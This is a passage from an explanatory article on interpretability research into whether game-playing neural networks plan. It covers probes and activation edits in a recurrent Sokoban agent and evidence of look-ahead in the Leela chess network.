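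| Fact | Layer 3, one square | Raw board, one square | Layer 3, 3×3 squares | Raw board, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square comparison is uneven, since the raw contents of an empty square are hardly enough to tell whether a box will ever cross it. The 3×3 comparison is fairer, and the gap is still wide. The probes on activations gain little from the extra squares, which suggests that the network stores information about each square at that square.

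Even the 3×3 baseline is weak. The trained agent always plays its most probable move, so the starting board determines the whole game. A powerful enough predictor could work out every label from that board, but a weighted sum over nine squares can't. The probes therefore show that the network has already computed information implicit in the board and stored it in a form that is easy to read. In the forecasting study, where a full neural network received the board as input, DRC's activations helped only moderately.

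Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of actions, such as "left in one move, up in two moves". They trained probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action 1 to 10 moves ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes but only slightly beat the raw-board baseline. The network seems to represent the paths of the player and boxes more clearly than the timing of their moves. If two boxes each have a planned path, the probes don't show which one the agent will push first.

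### Watching the plan form

When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths often had mistakes at first, such as a missing arrow, but the network almost always corrected them within a few moves. Box paths had fewer mistakes than player paths.

The plans also improved with more computation. The researchers held the agent still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games and decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks. The F1 score rose over the ticks in all three layers. This shows that the network builds the plan gradually, but not that it evaluates the plan. Any network that starts with an empty memory and passes information from square to square would need several ticks to form a plan, even if it never evaluated it.

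More specific evidence comes from the levels described earlier, where the obvious first push blocks the corridor. Bush and colleagues varied the corridor's length. With a length of 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time, but with a length of 14 it needed three moves of standing still to do the same. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far box, and the plan for the first push changed once the path reached the entrance. An agent with a fixed habit of keeping corridors open would not obviously need more time for longer ones.

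In the decoded plans, paths seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, in which a program works from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet. MuZero's search, by contrast, explores one line at a time and only goes forward. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues had found that a DRC agent also differed from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores positions one by one. The agent's benefit from thinking time on a level was unrelated to the number of positions A* examined.

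Search from both ends was also hard to rediscover. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, but withheld the original findings. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings on the researchers' list. They did best on the probing results and missed the search from both ends. The original paper was already public, so the models may have seen it in training.

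### What counts as evaluating a plan

Bush and colleagues give several kinds of examples in which the agent seems to evaluate its plan. In some, the first decoded path takes a box through a corridor where the player could never get behind it to push, and a few ticks or moves later the path goes another way. In others, two boxes start with paths to the same target, and one then gets a path to a different target.

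The researchers also changed the level during play. In all five examples where they added a wall across the planned path, the agent formed a new path around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter path, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suspect that the agent treats some plans as complete and stops looking for improvements.

They describe this part of the work as "qualitative evidence". They designed the levels by hand and picked a few to show, so we can't tell from the examples how often the agent drops a bad plan or a good one. We also can't tell from the pictures why a plan changed. The network may have predicted that the first path would fail, or the first path may have been an early guess that faded as more information arrived from the rest of the board.

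### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the plans influence the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. They took the 32 weights that a probe uses to score a label and added them to the 32 activations at a square:

new activations = old activations + weights for the label

If the network reads the label in the same way as the probe does, it should now treat the square as having that label.

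The researchers designed two sets of levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set the player has to walk to the part of the board with the boxes, and in the other the player has to push a box to a target. At every move, the researchers added "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction to the first square of the long route until the player or the box had used it. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and mirroring 25 originals.

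As a control, the researchers repeated the edits with the weights of untrained probes, scaled to about the same size. The table shows success rates averaged over five probes of each kind.

| Edited layer | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

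Agent routes in layer 3 have the highest success rate, but the box routes in that layer are the more convincing result. Random edits rarely sent a box the long way round, so the 80.6% success rate for box routes must depend on what the trained weights represent. For agent routes in layer 3, the random results had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so at least one of the five random probes must have worked in more than half of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to keep the agent off it.

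A follow-up experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers left the short route alone and edited only the long one, success fell in both sets of levels, but much more for agent routes than for box routes. They suggest that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding certain squares and relies less on avoidance when it plans paths for boxes.

The researchers also used edits to improve the agent's play. They made 200 corridor levels that the agent never solves without extra thinking time. In some runs, they added only the information that the player would step onto the square at the corridor entrance. They did not edit the plan for the box beside that square, which the agent would normally push onto it. In layer 2, this edit usually led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Editing only the box's direction worked no better than random edits in layer 2,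 although it worked in layer 3.

Bush and colleagues infer that the network checks for conflicts between plans, either in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. Their best evidence of evaluation is probably that changing one part of the plan caused a sensible change in another part. But the network may have learned a direct link between planning to step onto a square and not planning to push a box there, without predicting what would happen if it did push one.

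### Plans in single channels

A probe may rely partly on activations that the agent doesn't use. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues avoid this problem in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, revised 2026) by reading individual channels without a probe. Their DRC network has the same three layers and three ticks as the one Bush and colleagues studied, but they trained it separately, for 2 billion moves.

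The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. In one typical channel, a strong activation at a square means that when a box is there, the player will push it right. In some channels, the activation is strongly negative instead. They group the channels as follows.

| Group | Channels |
|---|---|
| Paths of boxes | 20 |
| Paths of the player | 10 |
| Paths that combine several directions | 29 |
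| Next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

They call the first three groups, 59 channels in total, *path channels*. Some represent roughly the next 10 moves, and others represent the period from about 10 to 50 moves ahead. This separation lets the network represent plans in which two boxes cross the same square at different times. If one box will soon move right across a square and another will later move down across it, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel and copies it to a short-term one after the first box has passed. The network therefore stores some rough information about when moves will happen.

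The labels are approximate. To check them, the researchers tried to reconstruct each channel's activations from the current positions of objects and the agent's future moves. For the box-path channels, the average correlation between the reconstructed and real activations was 66%, compared with 21% for reconstructions from current positions alone. The channels therefore contain information about the future, but also much that the labels don't cover. The researchers expect some mismatch because the channels also hold candidate routes that the network later discards.

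### Following a path from both ends

Because the path channels can be read directly, the researchers could use the weights between those channels to work out how a path grows. In the simplified example below, an arrow marks each square where the channel for pushing a box right is active.

```
square:            1   2   3   4   5   6
                   B   .   .   .   .   T
start              →               →
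one extension      →   →       →   →
two extensions     →   →   →   →   →
```

The path starts at squares 1 and 5. The weights that read the board detect the box on square 1 and activate the channel there. They also detect the target on square 6 and activate the channel at square 5, because a box pushed right from square 5 would land on the target.

Another set of weights, the *plan extension kernels*, then extends the path. Some copy the activation one square forward, because a box pushed right from square 1 will be on square 2. Some copy it one square backward, because a box must be pushed right from square 4 to reach square 5. Other kernels turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight when possible. Where a path should stop, such as at a target or a wall, other weights add negative values that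 cancel the extension.

The researchers traced this process on a 20×20 level with a dead end. One part of the path grows forward from the box and the other grows backward from the target. The backward part reaches a junction where it could continue straight up or turn left. Because this part traces the box's route in reverse, extending it up means the box would move down through these squares. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so the path continues up. It meets a wall, turns a corner and then runs into a second wall.

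At the second wall, the activation in the channel becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value spreads back along the path to the junction. There it weakens the previously dominant "down" activation, and the alternative, in which the box arrives from the left, becomes active. The backward path then grows along this new route until it meets the path coming from the box, so the network has backtracked out of a dead end even though no part of it was designed for backtracking.

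To check this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values near the second wall to positive ones. The network no longer backtracked, and its plan went straight through the wall. They then repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation right after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels. Because they selected moments that looked like backtracking, the test supports their account of how the network drops a path but doesn't show how often it backtracks or whether the dropped paths were bad.

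When a box has two possible paths, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good paths, both were active at first, but one disappeared within about two moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active.

### Removing and editing the path channels

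The trace explains how a plan forms, but not whether the agent needs it. To test this, the researchers erased what selected channels had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The channels could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next.

Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing more channels could explain part of this difference, so the researchers also erased a random set of 37 path channels. The solve rate fell by 41.3%, about four times as much as when they erased the 37 other channels. This is good evidence that the agent depends on the path channels' memory over several moves. The agent still solved some levels without this memory, perhaps because it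 can rebuild much of a short plan at every move.

The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They tested this on 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player paths together | 88.1% |
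| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Player paths | 53.2% |
| Box movements, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Player movements, using a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning, because these channels collect the next action from the path channels and pass it to the output, so changing them is almost the same as changing the output. The scores for the path channels are more informative. The player paths may score lower because they affect the action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude moves with a push.

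They conclude that probes pick up activations that merely correlate with the plan, and that single channels give better control. The results for player paths support this, with 53.2% for single channels and 20.7% for probes. For box paths, the advantage is less than 4 percentage points and the margins of error overlap. The probe scores are much higher than those from the 2024 study described earlier, so the two papers' figures probably shouldn't be compared directly.

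### Does the network prefer good plans?

Both studies give strong evidence that DRC forms plans and that the plans influence its actions. The path-channel study also strengthens the evidence that DRC evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues showed only that bad plans disappeared, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues identified a cause of the disappearance and stopped it by changing that cause. The extension kernels encode where a push will take a box, and the negative values mark pushes that can't happen. Together they perform part of the function of a world model, so the network seems to predict a consequence of its plan and drop the plan if it is impossible.

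Evaluation could also mean comparing how good the results of different plans would be, but the evidence that the network does this is weaker. The training reward includes a penalty for every move, so a shorter path earns more. To test whether the network represents this difference, the researchers used a level with one path of 7 squares and another of 13. They set the network's memory so that each path was missing only two squares, and the network chose the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path two, the network chose the shorter one.

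The network seems to choose whichever path connects first with a strong enough activation. This is usually the shorter path, because it takes fewer extensions to complete. This works well in normal play, but the network doesn't appear to calculate and compare path lengths. The test used only one level and an artificial starting state, so it is better evidence that the network can ignore path length than that it always does.

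Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the path activations to a value function, since targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and the network selects the path with the stronger activation. On this basis they present DRC as an example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained model that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether the term fits depends on how strictly one defines a goal. The network searches for a way to connect boxes to targets and rejects routes that fail, but the strength of a path mostly reflects whether the path is complete and unblocked and doesn't track the reward the agent would get.

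### Solving a 40×40 level

If the researchers understand how paths grow, they should be able to predict where the network fails and correct it. They trained it only on 10×10 boards. It could solve the 20×20 level with the dead end, but not the 30×30 or 40×40 versions. On those, the activation faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the two halves of the path never met. The researchers increased the weights that carry the memory forward, without further training, and the network then solved the 40×40 level.

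The paper's main text gives the increase as a factor of 1.4, but the more detailed appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack. The smaller factor is more likely to be correct. The normal output layer fits only 10×10 boards, so the researchers also had to replace it with a small probe that reads the next action from the last layer.

The result supports the diagnosis that paths fade with distance. It is weaker evidence for the exact role of the path channels, because the researchers increased the memory weights for all channels. When they increased only the path channels' weights, the method worked less well.

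### What remains unexplained

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no clear label. The researchers note that most of the individual extension kernels they picture don't show the ideal pattern described in the explanation, though many are shifted or slightly enlarged versions of it. The pattern becomes clear when they average over many kernels.

Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, which can save steps. The researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the player by one square, can make it choose a different plan, and not always a better one. When Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board, the network still formed paths from boxes to targets, but in some levels it later lost them.

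The path-channel study may explain another of their puzzling results, why the agents ignored a new shortcut after a wall disappeared. A completed path suppresses other paths, so a shorter one that opens up later may never become strong enough to replace it. Neither team tested this explanation.

The main findings do not depend on a single training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC networks and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and they found the same suppression between directions in most of them. They did not study other kinds of network, but Bush and colleagues did some preliminary work on a ResNet, which has no memory and passes each board once through 24 blocks of layers. Its box paths became easier to decode up to about the 10th block and its player paths up to about the 16th, as if it refined the plan from block to block instead of from tick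 to tick. But edits to the plan worked best in the first block, where the probes were less accurate. The block where a plan is easiest to read may therefore not be the one where it has the most influence.

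## Future moves inside the chess network Leela

Researchers could read the Sokoban network's plans because its memory is laid out like the board. Leela similarly has a separate list of numbers for each square of the chessboard, and Jenner and colleagues used this layout to look for future moves. Chess is a harder test because an opponent makes every second move and Leela has no repeated ticks in which to build up a plan. It chooses its move in one pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass.

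### One list of numbers per square

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues studied its network without the usual tree search, which looks ahead by design. Finding future moves in the full engine would therefore not show what the network had learned. Without the search, the network receives only the current position, so it must have computed any future moves found in its activations.

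The network still plays well without the search. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network alone reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Newer versions are stronger. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that a network with 191 million parameters solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles by playing its most probable move each time. The network Jenner's team studied has 109 million parameters.

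The network in Jenner's study learned from games that an earlier version of the engine played using search. In each position, training pushed the policy towards the moves that the search favoured. The network therefore has to reproduce the results of a search without running one, whether by looking ahead internally or by recognising familiar patterns.

Leela is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps a list for each word or part of a word. At the start, each list encodes which piece is on the square, if any, and which other squares a chess piece of some kind could reach from there in one move. Each layer then updates all 64 lists.

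Squares exchange information through *attention heads*. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information flows from one to the other. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which change with every position. Leela has 24 heads in each layer and 360 in total, which together compute about 1.5 million weights.

An extra module called smolgen adjusts these weights based on the whole board. This makes it harder to explain why a head sends information to a particular square, but researchers can still see where the information goes. Newer Leela networks keep both the 64 lists and this module, including the one fine-tuned in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026).

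To score a move, the network uses only the final lists for the move's source (the square the piece leaves) and target (the square it lands on). Jenner and colleagues therefore hypothesized that if the network stores its next move on that move's squares in the last layer, it may store later moves on their own squares in the middle layers.

Leela normally receives the seven previous positions along with the current one, but the experiments needed altered boards, which have no real history. Before the tests, the researchers therefore fine-tuned the network to play without the history, and the new version was as strong as the original. Sandmann and colleagues later found similar signs of look-ahead in the original network, so the fine-tuning probably did not create them.

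### Knight to g6, pawn takes, rook to h4

One puzzle from the study illustrates what the researchers were looking for. The black king is on h8 (the letter gives the column and the number gives the row). It is White's turn, and White has only one winning move.

| Move | Player | What happens | Target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | White | The knight moves to g6 and gives check | g6 |
| 2nd | Black | The pawn on h7 captures the knight, the only reply | g6 |
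| 3rd | White | The rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate | h4 |

The knight move loses a piece, and it is good only because the pawn's capture opens the h column for the rook. The h4 square is empty at the start, and the rook reaches it only on the third move. If Leela looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

The researchers needed many positions like this, where a simple pattern was unlikely to be enough, so they used a second, much weaker network to find them.

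### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. A program had picked these positions from human games because only one move keeps the player's advantage, and each comes with its principal variation. The weaker network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters, which makes it about 280 times smaller than Leela. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

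- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of 10% or less. This removed puzzles that a very simple network can solve.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, which limited the set to puzzles it solves.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single third move to look for.

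About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set, mainly because Little Demon 2 could solve so many of the others.

The networks evaluated each position in a line separately. Leela's probability for the rook move, for example, comes from the board after the pawn has captured the knight. The filter therefore guarantees that Leela finds the rook move once that position arises, but it doesn't guarantee that Leela represents the move two turns earlier.

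The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve the results, but they did decide to filter because of early results. Erik Jenner, who led the project, explains in a post about his team's paper that the first experiments used ordinary tactics puzzles and gave noisy, often small results. The results became cleaner as soon as the team discarded the puzzles that the weaker network could solve. This is a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but the size of the effects in the filtered set is weak evidence of how much Leela looks ahead in general.

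### Choosing the altered boards

Activation patching needs a second version of each puzzle. If the two boards are very different, almost every activation differs too, and patching makes many parts of the network look important. Jenner and colleagues wanted a small change that ruins the winning move for a reason that is hard to see.

For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred changes. It added a pawn, removed a pawn or moved some other piece to an empty square, making one change at a time. It then discarded most of the results, keeping a changed board only if:

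- Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10%;
- Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2, which is a drop from 10% to 8.3%, for example;
- Leela's evaluation of the position did not improve much, since this usually meant that the change had created an even better move, such as capturing an undefended queen.

The program picked the remaining board that changed Little Demon 2's policy the least. Patching between the original board and this one should mostly affect whatever Leela computes that the weaker network doesn't.

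In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6, between h4 and the king on h8. A piece there blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice no longer works. Little else in the position changes.

### Patching one square at a time

The researchers patched the list for one square in one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. In the knight puzzle, the most important square changes as the network processes the position:

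| Layers | Most important square | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The two boards differ only here |
| Middle | h4 | The rook would land here on the third move |
| Late | g6 | The network computes the knight move's score from this square |

The researchers expected the results for h6 and g6, which follow from how the network is built. Nothing in the design makes h4 important.

The same pattern held on average across the 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maximums averaged 0.55, even though picking the largest of 61 effects favors the other squares. If the third move's target were just one of several squares that happen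 to matter in a complicated position, its effect would not be so much larger.

The effect on individual puzzles varies a lot around the average. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they occur, often lowering a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show no effect at all. The researchers looked at some of these puzzles and could explain the missing effect in each, though Jenner added that this perhaps shouldn't convince anyone else.

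Patching the squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which may seem odd for a network that looks ahead. One explanation the researchers offer is that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, so the altered board may not change how the network represents it. Another is that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the network rate the player's first move any lower. If the network no longer represented the pawn's capture on g6, for instance, it would still rate the knight move highly. The squares that pieces leave also mattered much less than the squares they land on, and the researchers don't know why.

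The experiments gave similar results when they measured the change in Leela's value estimate, its predicted chance of winning, instead of the change in its policy. This is expected because both outputs come from the same 15 layers.

### A head that carries information from h4 to g6

The middle layers depend on h4 and the late layers on g6, so some component must move information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues searched for it by patching the output of one attention head at a time. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

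The researchers then looked at where this head sends information. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was from the third move's target to the first move's target. In the knight puzzle, this is the weight from h4 to g6. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", because it carries information about a later move to the square where the network scores the current move.

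To test this, they set that one weight, out of about 1.5 million, to zero and left the rest of the network alone. The log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The timing also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target was important around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target dominated after layer 12.

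But in most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5. The network may carry the same information in other ways, or it may not need that information in those positions. The experiment also doesn't show what the information is. It could be the future rook move, or only the fact that a rook can reach h4, which the network would also need if it were recognizing this type of sacrifice from a learned pattern.

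### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

Other heads match the way pieces move. In a "knight head", for example, information flows mainly between squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues inspected the weights in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly across the layers. They found at most a handful of queen heads, and suspect that the network handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

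The researchers proposed that Leela uses these heads to compute what a piece would do after a future move. For example, a rook on h4 would attack along the h column, and a rook head could carry that information from h4 to the king's square.

They tested this on puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, so that there were still later moves to work out. In the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move, they set to zero every weight that carries information out of that move's target square, except the weight leading to the square the piece comes from. They kept that weight so that the network could still represent the move itself. The knight puzzle is too short for this test, but the same edit would block all information leaving h4 through the 29 rook heads, except what goes to d4.

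In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. This edit is large, removing 63 weights in each of 29 rook heads, or 1,827 in total. However, blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The damage therefore depends on both the square and the piece.

This is probably the most specific evidence in the study. In a position like the knight puzzle, no rook is on h4 yet, so information leaving h4 along a rook's path is about what a rook could do there. The researchers caution that these heads probably also do many simpler jobs unrelated to look-ahead, and that look-ahead probably also involves heads they have not identified.

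### A probe for the third move

Patching shows that a square matters, but not what the network stores there. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to test whether the third move itself can be read from the network's activations. The probe is *bilinear*, meaning it scores pairs of activation lists, whereas an ordinary linear probe scores a single list. They based it on the attention head L12H12 because attention heads compute their weights in much the same way.

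The probe starts from the target of the first move, which Leela's own policy supplies. In the knight puzzle this is g6. It then gives each square y a score for how likely it is to be the target of the third move. Leaving out a constant, Jenner and colleagues define the score as

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6),

where h_y and h_g6 are the lists of 768 numbers for square y and for g6. U and V are tables of learned weights, and each reduces a list to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two short lists number by number and adding the results. The probe then converts the 64 scores into probabilities.

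Suppose the short lists had two numbers instead of 32. If the list for g6 were (1.5, 1) and the list for h4 were (2, 1), h4 would score 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. Another square with the list (0, 1) would score 1. Each extra point multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7, so the probe would give h4 about e³ ≈ 20 times the probability of the other square.

A second probe, with the same form but its own weights, takes the predicted target square and predicts which square the piece comes from. In the knight puzzle, given h4, it should predict d4.

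The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the target square of the third move mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Guessing among the 64 squares would give under 2%, and the same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The 92% accuracy must therefore depend partly on what Leela learned in training.

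A random network is a fairly weak baseline, though. As with the Sokoban forecasts, the probe may do better on Leela partly because Leela's encoding of the current board is easier to read. The 92% also applies only to positions with one clear line that Leela plays correctly, so it is not the accuracy to expect in an ordinary game.

Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would not have been convincing. It is obviously about future moves but shows only a correlation. The patching and attention experiments show causes, but connecting them with look-ahead takes some interpretation. Because their weaknesses differ, the results are more persuasive together than separately.

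Changing the predicted move and observing Leela's response would combine the two strengths. Jenner's team tried subtracting the probe's learned direction from Leela's activations. This often made Leela play worse, but so did other changes of similar size. They had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a particular different move. In Sokoban, by contrast, Bush and colleagues could use their probes' weights to make the agent push a box along a longer route. There is therefore stronger evidence for the Sokoban agent than for Leela that the network uses the specific information a probe decodes.

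### How much the choice of puzzles matters

The filter alone could not have produced these results, because it used only the outputs of the two networks, and a puzzle could pass without any sign of the third move in Leela's activations. But the filter affects which positions the results describe.

The filter strongly favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the first two moves have the same target square, as when the knight goes to g6 and the pawn captures it there, compared with 47% in the original set. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices are harder for the weaker network, so more of them pass the filter. Requiring an obvious reply probably contributes too, since recapturing is often the obvious move.

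The effects were generally much weaker when the first two moves had different targets. The average drop of 1.88 mostly reflects sacrifices and similar exchanges, and it would probably be smaller in a set with the original mix of puzzles. Most results followed the same overall pattern in both groups, but those for L12H12 did not. When the targets differed, removing the single weight from the third move's target to the first's had less effect than removing the other 4,095. The head may function differently in those positions.

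Cruz sorted the puzzles into finer groups and reached a similar conclusion. L12H12 had its largest average effect, 0.73, when the first two moves shared a target and the third landed elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. It mattered less in the other groups. In two groups where the second move had a different target from the first, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 therefore explains well how information about the third move reaches the first in one common type of puzzle, but it does not explain look-ahead in Leela generally.

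When g6 is the target of both the first move and the reply, L12H12 might be sending information there because of the reply. The researchers checked this on puzzles where the two targets differ. Blocking the flow to the reply's target had even less effect than blocking the flow to the first move's target, so the first move is the more likely reason.

The set also contains only puzzles that Leela solves, but signs of look-ahead appear even when its final answer is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on 8,648 puzzles for which the correct move appears in Leela's middle layers but not in its output. They found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller causal effects, and the probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The correct move still appeared at some stage in these puzzles, so the tests don't cover cases where it never does.

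None of these tests covers ordinary positions. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in such positions, where small advantages add up. Jenner writes in the comments on the post that the mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions, but this is only an impression. When Filan asked about positions with no visible effect, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always takes place but that simpler rules often settle the move first. The experiments can't show whether this is right or whether the network looks ahead only in some positions. Jenner, Cruz and Sandmann's team all studied the same Leela network, so it is unclear how far the details apply to other networks.

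### Look-ahead along one line

Within these limits, the study gives good evidence that information about the third move affects Leela's choice of the first. It does not show that Leela searches, because the experiments test only for the best line in each puzzle.

Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but describes another possibility in the post. The network might look ahead along only one promising line and, if that line looks bad, fall back on a move that is usually safe.

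The order of the network's computations is also unknown. It might start from the checkmate on h4 and work back to the knight move that makes it possible, or start from the knight move and evaluate it by what could follow. Jenner told Filan that the experiments don't distinguish between the two. The researchers know some of the squares and heads involved, but they can't give a step-by-step account like the one Taufeeque and colleagues later gave for the Sokoban network.

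Jenner found it "surprisingly easy" to get evidence of look-ahead while learning little about Leela's algorithm. He had expected that finding evidence of search would require understanding how the network works. The original plan was to probe for future boards instead of future moves, but this proved difficult. The result of a linear probe depends on how researchers encode the future board as a label, and a position can have several plausible futures. The network might represent only the most likely one, or a different board for each possible move. Positions with a single forced line avoid much of this difficulty, which is partly why the puzzles had to be chosen so selectively.

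The results also provide little evidence about Leela's objective. Jenner doubts that they could distinguish a network whose objective is to win from one with another objective that usually leads to winning. A future move in the activations shows part of the information the network uses, but not how it evaluates the resulting position.

The team briefly tested whether Leela considers more than one line. They set up a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a similar checkmate. Leela's value estimate stayed high when they interfered with the activations for one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. One would expect this if the network treats either checkmate as enough to win. The researchers never published the test, because they had no easy way to find many such positions automatically. Cruz later assembled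 609 puzzles to study alternative lines more systematically.

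## How many moves ahead Leela looks, and along how many lines

The evidence from the knight puzzle covers a single line of play, up to the third move. Cruz ran similar tests on the same Leela network for the fifth and seventh moves, and then on puzzles with two good first moves. The count includes both players' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

### Labelling puzzles by their target squares

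Patching a square replaces everything the network has stored there. If the fifth move lands on the same square as the first, patching that square changes what is stored about both moves, and the effect may have nothing to do with the fifth. Cruz therefore sorts puzzles by which moves share a target square.

Each puzzle gets a label with one digit per move, showing which square the move goes to. The first move's square is 1, each new square gets the next unused digit, and a move to an earlier square repeats that square's digit. In the knight puzzle, the knight goes to g6, the pawn captures it there and the rook goes to h4, so the label is 112. If the rook's move were not checkmate, and Black's queen captured the rook on h4 and White then moved a bishop to f7, the label would be 11223. Patching f7 would then test the fifth move alone. In a puzzle labelled 11231, patching can't isolate the fifth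 move because it goes to the same square as the first.

The labels also separate different kinds of position. Jenner and colleagues grouped puzzles by their first three moves only, so their 112 group included longer lines such as 11234. The labels ignore the squares that pieces leave, but Cruz also split the 112 puzzles by those squares and found no significant difference in the patching results.

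### The fifth move

For the fifth move, Cruz used the 22,500 puzzles from the earlier study and analysed only labels with at least 50 puzzles. In most groups, patching the fifth move's target lowered the log odds of the correct first move. The size of the drop, which Cruz shows in graphs, depended on how the last three moves were related:

| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
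|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves go to different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Barely visible |

The third move follows the same order in three-move puzzles, with the strongest effect for 112, then 123, then 122. Cruz infers that Leela processes the third and fifth moves similarly and has not learned a separate rule for each distance. The order holds across many groups, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the graphs that suggested the order are also the evidence for it, so it still needs a test on new puzzles.

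Probes give a similar estimate of how far ahead Leela looks. In puzzles labelled 12345, they predicted both players' moves from Leela's activations with high accuracy, usually best after layer 13. Accuracy mostly fell for later moves, though the fourth move was harder to predict than the fifth. Cruz suggests this is because Leela represents the opponent's moves less directly than its own. The choice of puzzles may also contribute, since it required an obvious reply only at the second move, and the opponent may have had several reasonable options at the fourth.

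### The seventh move

Few long puzzles meet the original conditions, so Cruz relaxed the conditions to collect about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines. The weaker network could now give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious. Leela had to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but not to the fifth or seventh.

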